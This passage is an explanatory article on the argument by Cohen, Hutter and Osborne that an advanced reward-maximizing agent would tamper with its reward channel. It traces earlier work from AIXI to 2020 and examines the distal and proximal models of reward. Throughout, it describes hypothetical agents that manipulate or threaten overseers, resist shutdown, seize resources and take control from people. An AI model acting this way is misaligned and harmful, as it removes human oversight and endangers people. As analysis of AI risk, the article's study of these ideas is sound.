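# The argument that a reward-maximizing AI would take control from people to protect its reward signal

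## Reward signals and the argument in outline

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from a numerical score, called reward, and aims to make its total as high as possible. Some researchers in AI safety argue that a capable enough program of this kind would have a reason to take control away from people, because people can lower the score, change the equipment that delivers it or switch the program off. The fullest version of the argument is in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, published in *AI Magazine*. Michael Cohen was then a doctoral student at Oxford, where Michael Osborne is a professor of machine learning, and Marcus Hutter is a professor of computer science at the Australian National University. They derive their conclusion from six numbered assumptions, so anyone who doubts it should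 be able to say which assumption fails. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen described this approach as pushing uncertainty about the future into the assumptions.

### How reinforcement learning works

The standard vocabulary is the one in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The agent is the part that learns and decides, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step, the agent receives some information about the environment (an observation) and takes an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is always a single number, and the loop repeats. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, has the same loop, as Demski and Garrabrant explain in *Embedded Agency* (2019).

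Cohen told Hear This Idea that the ultimate example of reinforcement learning might be a person at a computer who reports how happy she is with the world, and an AI that tries to make the world better according to her. Suppose the AI helps run her town, and every evening she types a satisfaction score between 0 and 1, which the AI receives as reward. The AI can send messages, draft bus timetables and place orders, and it sees the news, the town's accounts and her replies.

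The agent's policy is its rule for acting: for each situation, the probability that it will take each available action. To choose well, an agent can use a world-model, a learned predictor of the observations and rewards that will follow a given course of action. A chess program need not learn one, since its programmers can supply the rules. Nobody has a program for the real world, so the agent in the town has to work out from its own history what makes the score go up. (Researchers dispute whether systems that developers train on reward end up planning for reward at all. The argument concerns agents that do.)

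Because the agent cannot be sure what will happen, it maximizes expected reward, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. In an invented example, the world-model predicts that a new bus timetable will bring an evening score of 0.9 with probability one half and 0.3 otherwise, while the old timetable will bring 0.7 for certain. The new timetable's expected score is 0.6, so the old one is better for a single evening. But suppose one trial shows whether the new timetable works. If it does, the agent keeps it and gets 0.9 every evening from then on, and if it doesn't, the agent goes back to 0.7. Trying the new timetable lowers the expected score by 0.1 on the first evening and raises it by 0.1 on every later evening, so an agent maximizing total reward over more than two evenings should try it.

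How much the later evenings count depends on the discount rate, a number γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward according to how far off it is. The agent maximizes the expected value of

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where Rₜ₊₁ is the next reward, Rₜ₊₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent myopic. With γ close to 1 the agent is farsighted: a steady reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999. In the bus example the trial pays off whenever γ is above one half. The distance over which future rewards still affect the choice of action is the agent's planning horizon. Some tasks also break up into episodes, bounded stretches such as single plays of a game, and the agent then adds up reward within each one.

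Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent because reward defines the task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily." This convention is harmless when setting up a mathematical problem. In the town, though, the reward comes from a woman, a keyboard and some wiring, and the agent can affect all of them despite the convention.

### The satisfaction, the score and the signal

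The woman cares about how satisfied she is. The number she types measures her satisfaction, and the agent receives a number in a computer's memory that is normally the same as the one she typed. On most evenings all three match, but they can differ. She might type 0.9 because she has not yet heard that the reservoir is leaking, or a faulty program might change her 0.4 to 0.9 before it reaches the agent.

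The reward signal is the number that reaches the agent. The reward channel is the whole physical chain that delivers it, including the woman herself. The overseers are the people able to change the reward, alter the agent or switch it off. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes a related distinction between intended rewards, which encourage the task people want done, and observed rewards, which the agent receives.

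Specification gaming means earning a high observed reward without doing the intended task, while leaving the reward channel alone. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) gives the stock example of an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting checkpoint rewards and never finished the race. The channel worked correctly, but the designers had rewarded the wrong thing. Reward tampering means changing the channel itself so that it reports a higher number. Everitt and colleagues describe a real bug in a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A hypothetical capable agent could use the bug to give itself any score.

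Gaming and tampering also have different remedies. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike and colleagues discuss agents whose reward comes from a reward model, a program that learns from human feedback how to score behavior. They write that improving the reward model can in principle cure gaming, but that tampering bypasses the reward model or changes it. An agent might interfere with the feedback, the observations the model uses to judge behavior, the model's code, or the machine register that holds the result. In the town example, the woman plays the part of the reward model, and the agent could pressure her to type a higher number, send her false reports about the reservoir, edit the program that reads her keyboard, or overwrite the memory cell. Better judgment would help her a little against the false reports and not at all against the overwritten cell.

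An older word for tampering is wireheading. It suits a 1954 experiment that Everitt and colleagues list among their examples, in which researchers put electrodes into the pleasure centers of rats' brains and the rats pressed the button so persistently that they neglected food and sleep. Everitt and colleagues mention the word as a name for an agent interfering with the program that computes its reward, and Cohen and colleagues mention it as a name for an agent intervening in any way in the provision of its own reward. The newer terms are also used inconsistently. *Honesty to Subterfuge* treats tampering as an advanced form of specification gaming, and Leike and colleagues put both under "reward hacking." The distinction between tampering and specification gaming matters here because the 2022 argument is about tampering, and it holds even if the woman never gives a mistaken score.

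### The argument in five steps

Cohen gave British MPs a short version in January 2023, in oral evidence that forms part of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). An owner can train a dog with treats, he said, but a dog that finds the treat cupboard can help itself. Someone who goes into the woods to train a bear with a bag of treats will probably lose the bag. The method of training is the same in both cases, and what changes the outcome is whether the animal can take over the supply. For the agent in the town, the argument goes like this:

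1. The agent models where its reward comes from. Cohen's illustration is an agent that meets one unfamiliar video game after another and plays each fifty times. To do well, it must spend the early plays finding out what earns reward.
2. It finds that the arriving number is what counts. Two hypotheses fit its records equally well: that reward tracks the woman's satisfaction (the distal model, or μdist) and that reward is whatever number comes through the channel (the proximal model, or μprox). If the agent once arranges for the two to differ, it receives the number in the channel, and the distal model is refuted. (The paper makes the point with a "magic box" in the woman's place.)
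3. It sees that people can change that number. She can type 0.2, a technician can replace the program, and the council can cut the power.
4. It plans far ahead, so that thousands of future evenings weigh on what it does tonight.
5. So it secures the channel against them, by taking control from everyone who could interfere.

The agent's interests diverge from the woman's at step 2. An agent that believed the distal model would expect a takeover to reduce its reward, since, as Cohen told Hear This Idea, she might well be dissatisfied with having the world taken over on her behalf. Under the proximal model, her dissatisfaction matters to the agent only if it can still affect the reward channel.

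Cohen's interviewers resisted Step 5 the most, asking why the agent would not simply hack its own memory and stop there, which looks far easier than taking control from people. He answered that people would notice and shut it down, so the hack alone would be a poor way to get maximal reward for long. The agent would also have to prevent anyone from undoing the hack. This reply depends heavily on the agent's planning horizon, because an agent that cares only about its immediate reward has no reason to guard against a later shutdown.

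Cohen and colleagues number their assumptions 1 to 6. Their own words are in quotation marks below.

| Assumption | Step it supports |
|---|---|
| 1. On "the dynamics of the unknown environment," a sufficiently advanced agent will do "at least human-level hypothesis generation" | Step 1 (modeling the source of reward) and step 3 (seeing that people can change it) |
| 2. An advanced agent that has to plan without being certain will probably "understand the costs and benefits of learning" and "act rationally according to that understanding" | Step 2 (deciding to test the two models) |
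| 3. An advanced agent is unlikely to have "a large inductive bias against the hypothetical goal μprox" in favor of μdist, "which we want the agent to learn" | Step 2 (taking the proximal model seriously) |
| 4. "The cost of experimenting to disentangle μprox from μdist is small according to both" | Step 2 (running the test) |
| 5. An achievement is "probably possible for an agent with a rich enough action space" unless people could conceivably find "theoretical arguments" against its possibility | Step 5 (a way to secure the channel exists) |
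| 6. In a game that can be won, a sufficiently advanced agent will probably "be able to beat a suboptimal agent" | Step 5 (the agent prevails over people) |

An inductive bias is a learner's leaning towards some hypotheses before it sees any evidence. A "rich enough action space" is a wide enough range of things the agent can do. In Assumption 6, the suboptimal agent is humanity, and the game is control of resources and infrastructure. Three of the six assumptions support only step 2, so that step depends on more assumptions than any other. Step 4 has no assumption of its own because Cohen and colleagues already describe the agents as long-range planners. How far ahead an agent plans does affect Assumption 4, since an agent that cares about only five more rewards may give up a large share of them by experimenting. Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent should not behave as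 the argument describes.

### What the argument does not claim

Cohen does not say that present systems behave this way. In the University of Oxford's web article *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, he called the agents "hypothetical," and he told Hear This Idea that it was plausible, though not particularly likely, that they are another 80 years off. He also doubts that a weaker version of the argument holds for moderately capable agents, since people would switch off any agent that seemed to behave badly, and the agent would therefore do better by behaving well. This makes the claim hard to test, because we would see good behavior from systems that people can still switch off whether the argument is right or wrong.

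The argument also does not require malice from the AI or its operators. In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter wrote that the trouble would not come from evil or foolish operators giving the wrong rewards at the wrong times. The agent can always use more energy to reduce the risk that something, such as an asteroid or a meddling human, will disrupt its reward, and people need some of the same energy to grow food. Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would not survive this competition, but the harm would be a by-product of the agent's pursuit of reward.

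The claim also does not apply to many kinds of AI. Cohen told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the risk comes from a specific subclass of algorithms, agents that plan over the long term using a learned model of the world. He excluded programs that only make predictions, and programs that imitate people, which he thought no more likely to take over the world than the people they imitate. Even a chess-playing agent trained on reward probably falls outside the claim, because the hypothesis "I get reward when I win" is so much simpler than one involving a planet, a computer and a simulated game that the agent would never test the more complex one. ChatGPT is harder to classify because, as Cohen described it on the podcast, it predicts human text and also tries to score well on a reward signal from its training. Knowing that a product is a chatbot is therefore not enough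 to tell whether the argument covers it.

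## Earlier versions of the argument, from AIXI to 2020

Most of the steps in the 2022 argument are older than the paper. Some started as remarks about an idealized agent that nobody can build, and others came from separate work on why capable agents might seek resources. Researchers took about twenty years to combine them.

### AIXI and its formula

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, where he called its reward "credit." In 2003 he published *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which he describes as a gentle introduction to AIXI. He wanted a mathematical definition of intelligence. He observes that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not settle how to drive a car, because that problem is hard to state precisely.

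Marcus Hutter's definition of AIXI combines two theories that had no previous connection, according to his *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009). Sequential decision theory describes how an agent can collect the most reward in a world whose workings it already knows. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction describes how to make predictions when those workings are unknown. It considers every computer program that would have produced the data so far and weights each one by the chance that a series of fair coin flips would spell it out. Each extra bit in a program halves that chance, so simpler explanations count for more.

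AIXI applies the method to programs that take the agent's actions as input and produce observations and rewards as output. Each program is a candidate for the agent's whole environment. At step k, AIXI takes the action

yₖ = arg max_y max_p Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q)

- yₖ is the chosen action, and "arg max_y" picks the action y for which the rest of the expression is largest.
- p is a policy, here a complete plan for responding to whatever happens. "max_p" takes the best policy among those that agree with the agent's past actions and continue with y.
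- q is a program. "Σ_q" adds up over every program that, given the agent's past actions, would have output exactly the observations and rewards it has received.
- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so 2^(−ℓ(q)) is Solomonoff's weight.
- V(p, q) is the total reward from step k to some last step m if policy p acts in environment q.

Hutter calls the choice of m, which fixes the planning horizon, the only significant arbitrary element in the model.

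The formula doesn't distinguish reward for good work from reward that the agent arranged for itself, because V only adds up numbers. Some of the programs in the sum simulate a town with a woman, a keyboard and a memory cell, and some of the policies AIXI considers overwrite that cell, so it scores tampering the same way it scores any other plan.

In an invented example, AIXI has ten more evenings in the town and can earn 0.7 an evening by honest work, or 7 in total. It could instead overwrite the memory cell that holds its score. Two programs reproduce its history, because it has never tried this. In the careful-town program, a technician notices and switches the agent off, so overwriting brings a total of 0. In the careless-town program, nobody notices, and the total is 10. If the careful-town program is two bits shorter, it has four times the weight, and overwriting has an expected total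 of 2, against 7 for honest work. If the careless-town program is two bits shorter, overwriting has an expected total of 8, and the agent overwrites the cell. When AIXI doesn't tamper, it is because it estimates that tampering would fail.

More experience of honest work would not settle the matter. Solomonoff proved that his predictions converge on the truth whenever a computable process generates the data, and a version of this result holds for AIXI. But Hutter points out that the guarantee covers only the actions the agent takes, and that choosing well also requires accurate predictions about the actions it does not take. In his example, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven," where every later reward is 1, or to "hell," where every later reward is 0. The good action depends on which of two environments the agent is in, so no agent can do well in both. An agent faces the same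 kind of gamble if an attempt at tampering might end in permanent shutdown.

AIXI is uncomputable, so no machine can run it exactly. Hutter defined a version with limits t on computing time and l on program length, but its computing time per step grows as t · 2ˡ, which makes it impractical for anything beyond toy problems. Claims about what AIXI would do are therefore deduced from its definition and can't be checked against its behavior.

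### What Hutter said about manipulated teachers

Hutter saw part of the problem himself. He explains that reinforcement learning is one-sided, with the environment giving rewards and the agent having to learn, because people will eventually be the environment and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong." Towards the end of the 2003 article, he argues that a real-world robot earns less reward when it malfunctions, so a robot that maximizes reward will also maintain itself. He adds that sufficiently intelligent agents may increase their rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening their human "teachers."

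He called this a general sociological problem that successful AI will cause, not a fault of AIXI, since any intelligence superior to people can manipulate them. Where there are no people to manipulate, for instance where the reward serves a survival function, he thought AIXI might hack into its reward feedback directly. But he expected it to resist, as most people resist hard drugs, because the hack would probably not help it survive in the long run.

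Hard drugs damage the body that the pleasure depends on, but an agent that fixes its own score at 1 loses nothing as long as it keeps running. Hutter's view seems to have changed since then. In the abstract of a later talk, he describes very intelligent agents as a potential hazard unless their goals align with human ones, and recommends AIXI as a tool for studying the problem rigorously.

### The delusion box

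Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analyzed an agent that can deceive itself in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They give an AIXI-like agent a device called the delusion box. Everything the environment sends back passes through the box before it reaches the agent, and the agent writes the program that the box runs. The agent can leave its observations unchanged or replace them with anything it likes. In the town, this would be like letting the agent write the software between the woman's keyboard and its memory.

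They compare four kinds of agent, which differ only in what they maximize.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | Sets the box to report the highest reward |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a fixed goal, judged from its observations | Sets the box to show the goal as reached |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Sets the box to an output that it can always predict |
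| Knowledge-seeking | Information about which environment it is in | Has no lasting use for it |

The goal-seeking agent matters because it deceives itself even though it receives no reward. It judges success by its observations, which the box controls. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids this because it gains only when an observation rules out some of the environments it had thought possible. It can already predict any output it programmed itself, so that output rules out nothing, and the agent does better by looking at the real world.

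Ring and Orseau then move the agent's code into the environment, where events can rewrite it. In Hutter's model, AIXI's program sits outside the environment and nothing can alter it. Under conditions they consider reasonable, the reinforcement-learning agent now behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. The box can give it full reward at every step, so the remaining danger is that something changes its code. Hutter had expected concern for survival to keep AIXI from hacking its reward, but in this model the agent hacks its reward and then acts only to survive.

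These results are also deductions about agents that nobody can run, and they assume that the agent is given the box. A real agent would have to build one, and people could take it away.

### From self-deception to taking power

An agent that only deceives itself is useless but not necessarily dangerous. Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) gave the first reason to expect worse. Omohundro argued that even a robot built to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being switched off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources regardless of other people's safety, because all of this would help it win. His general claim was that power is useful for almost any goal, which would include keeping its reward high. He did not apply the claim to reward tampering, and he thought that advanced systems would try to protect their measures of success against counterfeits.

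Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in his criticism of Hutter's AIXI model that such an agent would seize its reward channel and remove people who might interfere with it. He treated the people who control the reward as obstacles, but he made the objection informally and did not list its premises.

Daniel Dewey stated the objection more formally in *Learning What to Value* (2011). According to the forum post *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games*, he showed that AIXI-like agents will generally find and modify the parts of their environment that generate their rewards. In the town, the woman is one of those parts. Dewey concluded that designers could not fix the problem by arranging rewards more cleverly, because the agent would still pursue reward rather than their goals. He proposed agents that treat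 what they observe as evidence about an unknown goal.

Bill Hibbard, in his 2012 work on model-based utility functions, looked instead for conditions under which the problem disappears. He argued that it does when an agent has some foreknowledge of its environment, has a utility function (its own standard for ranking outcomes) in place of a reward function, and applies that function to its internal model of the world. Such an agent would gain nothing from a delusion box, because a false reading does not improve the world it believes it is in. Like Hutter, Hibbard started from people and drugs, but his explanation was different. He held that most people refuse drugs because they foresee that addiction would change their motives in ways that are bad by their present preferences. He attributed the problem to agents that judge success by their inputs, and left open whether developers would build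 the other kind.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) explained why an agent that only wants a high reward signal might still use up the world. More resources can always make the signal a little safer, so the agent has no natural stopping point. Bostrom called this kind of failure infrastructure profusion, meaning that the agent turns everything within reach into equipment for its goal. Cohen and Hutter later gave the same reason in terms of energy.

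In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues moved the discussion from idealized agents to engineering. They noted that physical objects, such as sensors or transistors, compute any real reward, and that an agent with a wide enough range of actions could tamper with them. They were especially concerned about systems in which a person supplies the reward, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. They argued that an agent doing this is not malfunctioning, since for the agent a flaw in the reward is a way to get reward.

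*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) combines these ideas in its opening pages. It describes a recipe for directing a powerful agent: build a reward signal that expresses people's satisfaction, design an algorithm that maximizes it, and make sure that doing the task earns more reward than anything else could. The last condition fails if the agent can take over, because by "neutralizing all intelligent threats to it (read: people)," it can secure its position and give itself maximal reward for the rest of its lifetime. The paper cites Bostrom for the takeover, Amodei for the view that hijacking the reward is correct behavior for a reward maximizer, and Omohundro for the tendency to seek power. It adds a claimed exception, an agent that works with its operator in a sealed room and cares only about reward it receives before the door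 opens.

### What the earlier versions took for granted

The same 2020 paper concludes that AIXI would eventually seek arbitrary power in order to intervene in its own reward, and that this "follows straightforwardly from the directive to maximize reward." Cohen later told Hear This Idea that past arguments about AI risk had missed that the distal model, like the proximal one, fits an agent's past rewards well.

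In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022), Cohen concedes that past discussions of alignment assumed reinforcement learners would entertain only the proximal model, and that critics are right to find this unlikely. But he thinks the critics go too far when they infer that, because an agent will probably consider the distal model, it will consider only that model.

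His complaint fits the informal versions better than it fits AIXI. Hutter's formula sums over every program that matches the agent's history, so it includes both models from the start. The claim that AIXI would end up acting on the proximal model was left unargued. In the two-program example above, the agent's choice depended on which program was shorter, and nothing in the older literature shows that the relevant programs would have the relative lengths the argument needs.

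Later in the 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues ask whether an agent might suppose that its reward is the number stored in the computer, not the number the operator gives. They treated this as a technical obstacle to one safe design and looked for a way to make the agent prefer the harmless supposition. In 2022, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne made the problem the center of the argument. They write in the abstract that an agent that receives a large reward may conclude that what satisfied people was the sending of the reward itself, and that "no observation can refute that."

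## Two explanations of the same reward: the number or what it stands for

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne use a thought experiment to defend the claim that no observation can refute this conclusion. In it, someone has already solved the problem of measuring what people want, and the agent still can't tell what its reward is about. The thought experiment responds to the worry that the claim is too strong, since an agent that works among people ought to pick up plenty of evidence about what they want.

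### The magic box

Suppose a magic box has a screen that always correctly shows how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. Cohen told Hear This Idea that the box is meant to set aside the real difficulty that any ordinary report on the state of the world might be flawed. The box's owner wants an AI to improve the world, so she points a camera at the screen. A character-recognition program turns the picture into a number, and the AI receives this number as its reward.

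Some physical system, here a camera, has to carry the number from the box to the agent. Cohen's interviewers asked why the owner couldn't just tell the AI to make the world better. He answered that the program has no place for such an instruction, because it chooses actions based on its observations. He had seen no convincing proposal for turning a line of text into a program that does what the text means, although he didn't think it impossible. Chatbots do now act on written instructions, but their developers got them to do so partly by training them on a reward signal, which also has a physical channel.

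In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter point out that every reward in the agent's long record matches both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. Nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, so two models explain the past rewards equally well. The distal model is that reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal model is that it equals the number the camera sees. Cohen took the terms from the "problem of distal content," a puzzle in philosophy about why seeing a tree gives us thoughts about the distant tree rather than the light striking the eye.

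A better box would not help. The box guarantees that the screen matches the world, and the two models disagree about something else, namely whether reward follows the screen or the camera. This is why Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" for the problem. It suggests that designers could avoid the trouble by thinking harder about what to reward, and the owner of the box is already rewarding exactly the right thing. An agent that was sure of the distal model would behave well by assumption, because it would be trying to make the world as good as possible. (Cohen adds that it might still seek power, to make certain that everything went well.)

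With an ordinary measure, the proximal model can predict rewards better than the distal model. Suppose the woman in the town has a bad day and means to type 0.4, but types 0.9 by mistake. The agent reads her complaints in the evening's messages and receives a reward of 0.9, which the proximal model predicted and the distal model did not. A capable agent would notice some errors of this kind, and each would be evidence against the distal model. The magic box makes no such errors, so it is the most favorable case for the distal model, and even there the two models predict rewards equally well.

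### Weighing the two models

Bayes's rule says how far an observation should shift an agent's confidence from one hypothesis to another:

P(μprox | data) / P(μdist | data) = [P(μprox) / P(μdist)] × [P(data | μprox) / P(data | μdist)]

The first bracket on the right is the prior odds, or how likely the agent thought one model was relative to the other before it saw the data. The second compares how probable the data were under each model.

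Suppose the agent in the magic box example initially gives the distal model a probability of 0.999 and the proximal model 0.001. It then receives ten thousand ordinary rewards. Both models predict the same number every time, so the second bracket is exactly 1 for each observation and the odds stay at 999 to 1 in favor of the distal model. More training of this kind would not strengthen the agent's belief in the distal model.

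Now suppose a sheet of paper with 0.90 written on it comes between the box and the camera while the box reads 0.41, and the reward is 0.90. Under the proximal model, the probability of this reward is close to 1. The distal model predicted 0.41, so under it a reward of 0.90 could only come from a fault with a probability of one in a million. The second bracket is therefore about a million, and the new odds are a million divided by 999, or about 1,000 to 1 in favor of the proximal model. This one observation reverses the prior odds of 999 to 1 in favor of the distal model, which ten thousand other observations had left unchanged.

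For the test to work, the agent has to know that the box still read 0.41 behind the paper. Otherwise the higher reward would also fit the distal model, since the world might have improved. A second camera would show what the box read, and the agent could also infer it from its general knowledge that the world doesn't get twice as good in a minute. The same kind of evidence could come from an accident, if the character-recognition program misread 0.31 as 0.81 while the agent had another view of the screen.

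A stronger prior against the proximal model would take more tests to overcome. If the agent started at odds of a billion to 1 against the model, one test would leave the odds at a thousand to 1 against, and a second would bring them to a thousand to 1 in favor, provided that a rare fault in the first test didn't make one in the second more likely. So a bias against the proximal model protects people mainly by making the agent think the test isn't worth running.

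Evidence can also shift the agent's beliefs in only one direction. Cohen notes that the box and camera hypotheses belong to a larger class, since reward might also equal the number sent down a wire after the camera. The table adds the memory cell from which the agent's program reads its reward, and shows which hypotheses remain possible after each of three kinds of interference with the chain from the box to that cell.

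| Reward equals the number… | Paper before the camera | False signal on the wire | Memory cell overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| on the box | fails | fails | fails |
| the camera sees | survives | fails | fails |
| on the wire | survives | survives | fails |
| in the memory cell | survives | survives | survives |

The explanation in the last row always matches the reward, because the program counts the number in that cell as reward. Cohen and colleagues write in one version of the 2022 abstract that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent," where the message is the number and the referent is the state of the world that it reports. To favor the referent, the agent would need to see a reward that differed from the message, which is impossible because the reward is the message. It makes little difference to people whether the agent ends up believing in the camera, the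 wire or the cell, because all three are versions of the proximal model and give the agent a reason to control the reward channel.

### Whether the agent would think of it

Bayes's rule only shifts confidence among hypotheses that the agent already has. An agent that never thought of the camera would keep attributing its reward to the box because it had no other explanation. Assumption 1, that a sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do, is meant to rule this out. People who hear about the magic box usually see the problem with the camera as soon as someone mentions the sheet of paper, so human-level ability would be enough.

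Cohen first defends the assumption with the example of an agent that talks with a depressed patient. A human therapist forms hypotheses about what causes the depression and what might relieve it, and he finds it hard to imagine an agent outperforming her unless it can do this at least as well. This is a good argument that competence requires hypotheses, but these are about the patient, and the therapist doesn't need a theory of how her own salary reaches her bank account.

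The run of unfamiliar video games comes closer, because the agent has to find out what its reward depends on. When Cohen put this case to critics on Twitter, they replied that an agent could play as people do, starting with some idea of what counts as success and revising it during play. Cohen answered that reward is the only measure of success in such a game, so "find out what causes success and do it" describes the same behavior as "find out what causes reward and do it." He added that an agent that had learned to approach new games this way would at least consider the same approach elsewhere, and would find that it worked there too.

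He is right that the two descriptions are equivalent within a game. But a player who asks what earns points is usually thinking about coins and enemies, not the console's memory. The games show that a capable agent must ask where its reward comes from, but they don't show how far outside the game it will look for the answer.

Cohen has also conceded that Assumption 1 is poorly worded and regrets not making its scope clear. It mentions only the "dynamics of the unknown environment," which he takes to include how the environment produces reward, so an agent that satisfies the assumption does model the origin of its reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner disputes that trained agents generally pursue reward in the first place.

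### Whether the agent would take it seriously

An agent can consider a hypothesis but give it so little weight that it never matters. Assumption 3 is that an advanced agent probably won't have an inductive bias this large against the proximal model. The agent doesn't have to prefer the proximal model or even find the two models equally likely. The Conversation describes such an agent as one without "strong innate convictions" about minor details of the world.

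Cohen says whether the assumption holds can depend on the agent and on the setting it is in. He gives the chess program as an example where it fails, because the proximal model is so much more complex than the distal one that the proximal model isn't worth testing. The program would also have trouble testing it, since its only actions are chess moves. When an interviewer wondered how it could experiment at all, Cohen imagined it trying to send a message to the people watching through its pawn moves.

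Developers can get useful work out of such confined agents. Cohen mentions AlphaTensor, which searches a fairly small space of mathematical possibilities for faster ways to multiply matrices. If most advanced agents worked like this, Assumption 3 would usually fail and the argument would apply to few of them. He expects otherwise, for two reasons. First, someone has to notice which toy-world problems have useful solutions, and an AI strong enough to be dangerous could do this better than people, so its operators would have little reason to confine it to one toy world. Second, he expects developers to build agents on pretrained world-models, much as they now build products on pretrained networks. An agent that already has a detailed model of computers, cameras and infrastructure needs very little added to express the proximal model.

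The first reason assumes that operators think only about usefulness. An operator who accepted the 2022 argument would have good reason to keep the agent in the toy world even if a freer agent earned more. The second reason seems much stronger, because it depends only on what an agent must know to do its job. The agent in the town can't order parts for the power station or repair the council's computers without knowing how computers store numbers.

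Cohen's other defense compares a large bias with dogmatism. An agent that dismissed the proximal model without evidence would be dismissing a hypothesis that a sensible person would consider reasonable, and it would probably be dismissing many other reasonable hypotheses too. History suggests that dogmatism makes people less competent in general, so he expects that dangerously capable agents won't be dogmatic.

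Some trained agents seem to be dogmatic in this sense. In a failure called goal misgeneralization, an agent trained in a video game where the star it must reach is always at the right-hand edge may learn to go right, and keep going right when the star is somewhere else. Reaching the star and going right explained its past rewards equally well, and it settled on going right. On the podcast, Cohen called this a failure to generate and test hypotheses, and said there are limits to how advanced such an agent can be. A better agent would try the explanation it thought more likely and change course as soon as the reward failed to come. He noted that in some of these experiments the agent probably receives no reward after training, so it has no chance to correct itself, and he expects such agents to be of limited use in some settings.

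This reply works well for stars but less well for the magic box. In the star case, an agent that goes the wrong way loses reward, so a more open-minded agent would beat it. But an agent that wrongly ignores the proximal model loses nothing until someone interferes with the channel, because until then both models recommend the same actions. Competition between agents would therefore select against general dogmatism, as Cohen says, but only weakly against a bias confined to hypotheses about the reward channel. It is unclear whether anyone knows how to build a bias that narrow.

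### Attempts to break the tie

One of Cohen's interviewers suggested teaching the agent the difference between the number and what it stands for by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training. If the operators do this and change nothing else, the agent receives the number on the paper as reward, which refutes the distal model.

So the people staging the examples would need to mark them as wrong. Suppose they press a button that tells the agent "this reward does not count" whenever the paper is in place. Cohen replied that the proximal model can be amended slightly to fit this, so that reward is the number the camera sees as long as nobody is pressing the button. The model can predict anything for the moments when someone is pressing it, because no reward that counts arrives to contradict the prediction. If the agent then covers the camera itself and keeps people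 away from the button, the amended model still predicts a high reward.

The operators might instead keep the paper in place and send the box's true number to the agent by another route. This would refute the hypothesis about the camera (the table's second row) but not the one about the memory cell (the last row), because the true number still has to reach that cell.

The button still helps a little, because it makes the proximal model slightly longer and leaves the distal model unchanged, and an agent that favors short hypotheses will give the longer model slightly less weight. Cohen thought that repeated amendments like this might make the proximal model so complex that the agent never considered it, and he wanted people to find out whether the approach was reasonable. If each amendment added ten bits to the proximal model, and each bit halved the model's weight, as in Solomonoff's scheme,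 one amendment would divide that weight by about a thousand, and three would divide it by about a billion. But each amendment adds that much only if it is unrelated to the others. Once the agent has formed the general idea of "times when the operators say the reward doesn't count," a second or third button may add almost nothing.

Cohen had already tried a more direct method in the 2020 paper on an agent sealed in a room with its operator. If the agent took its reward to be the number stored in a memory cell, it might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would later change that number. Cohen and colleagues therefore wanted the agent to prefer models in which nothing it does to the outside world can affect the rewards it is working for.

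Cohen and colleagues penalize world-models for using memory. Each model gets a prior weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the amount of working memory the model uses to get from the agent's actions to its rewards within an episode. Suppose β is one half and the unwanted model needs ten more cells of memory than the wanted one. The unwanted model then starts with about a thousandth of the wanted model's weight. Ordinary experience is unlikely to close the gap, because both models predict it equally well. The agent plans with only the most probable model, so the wanted model only has to remain more probable than the unwanted one. Cohen and colleagues prove that as the penalty becomes more severe, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1.

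The proof assumes that a harmful model which predicts accurately must use more memory than the true one, because it has to represent the outside world as well as the room. The paper supports this with data from a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning programs, where memory use among the better performers rose with the size of the environment, and calls the result a proof of concept. Even if the assumption holds, the method depends on the agent being able to predict its rewards without modeling anything outside the room while the door is shut. The agent in the town has to model the outside world to do its work, so the same penalty on memory use would apply to the models that make it useful.

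A last possibility is to bias the agent so strongly towards some other goal that it never considers reward. Cohen's example is a chatbot convinced that its goal is to get the user to say something like "Perfect, that's great." The chatbot learns whether it has succeeded through a microphone, so its goal could concern either what the user says or what the microphone picks up. Both explanations fit the evidence equally well, as they did with the box and the camera. Cohen thinks this will happen to any agent that learns about its goal as it goes along, because its evidence about the goal has to arrive through some physical channel.

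### Simplicity in a system trained on human text

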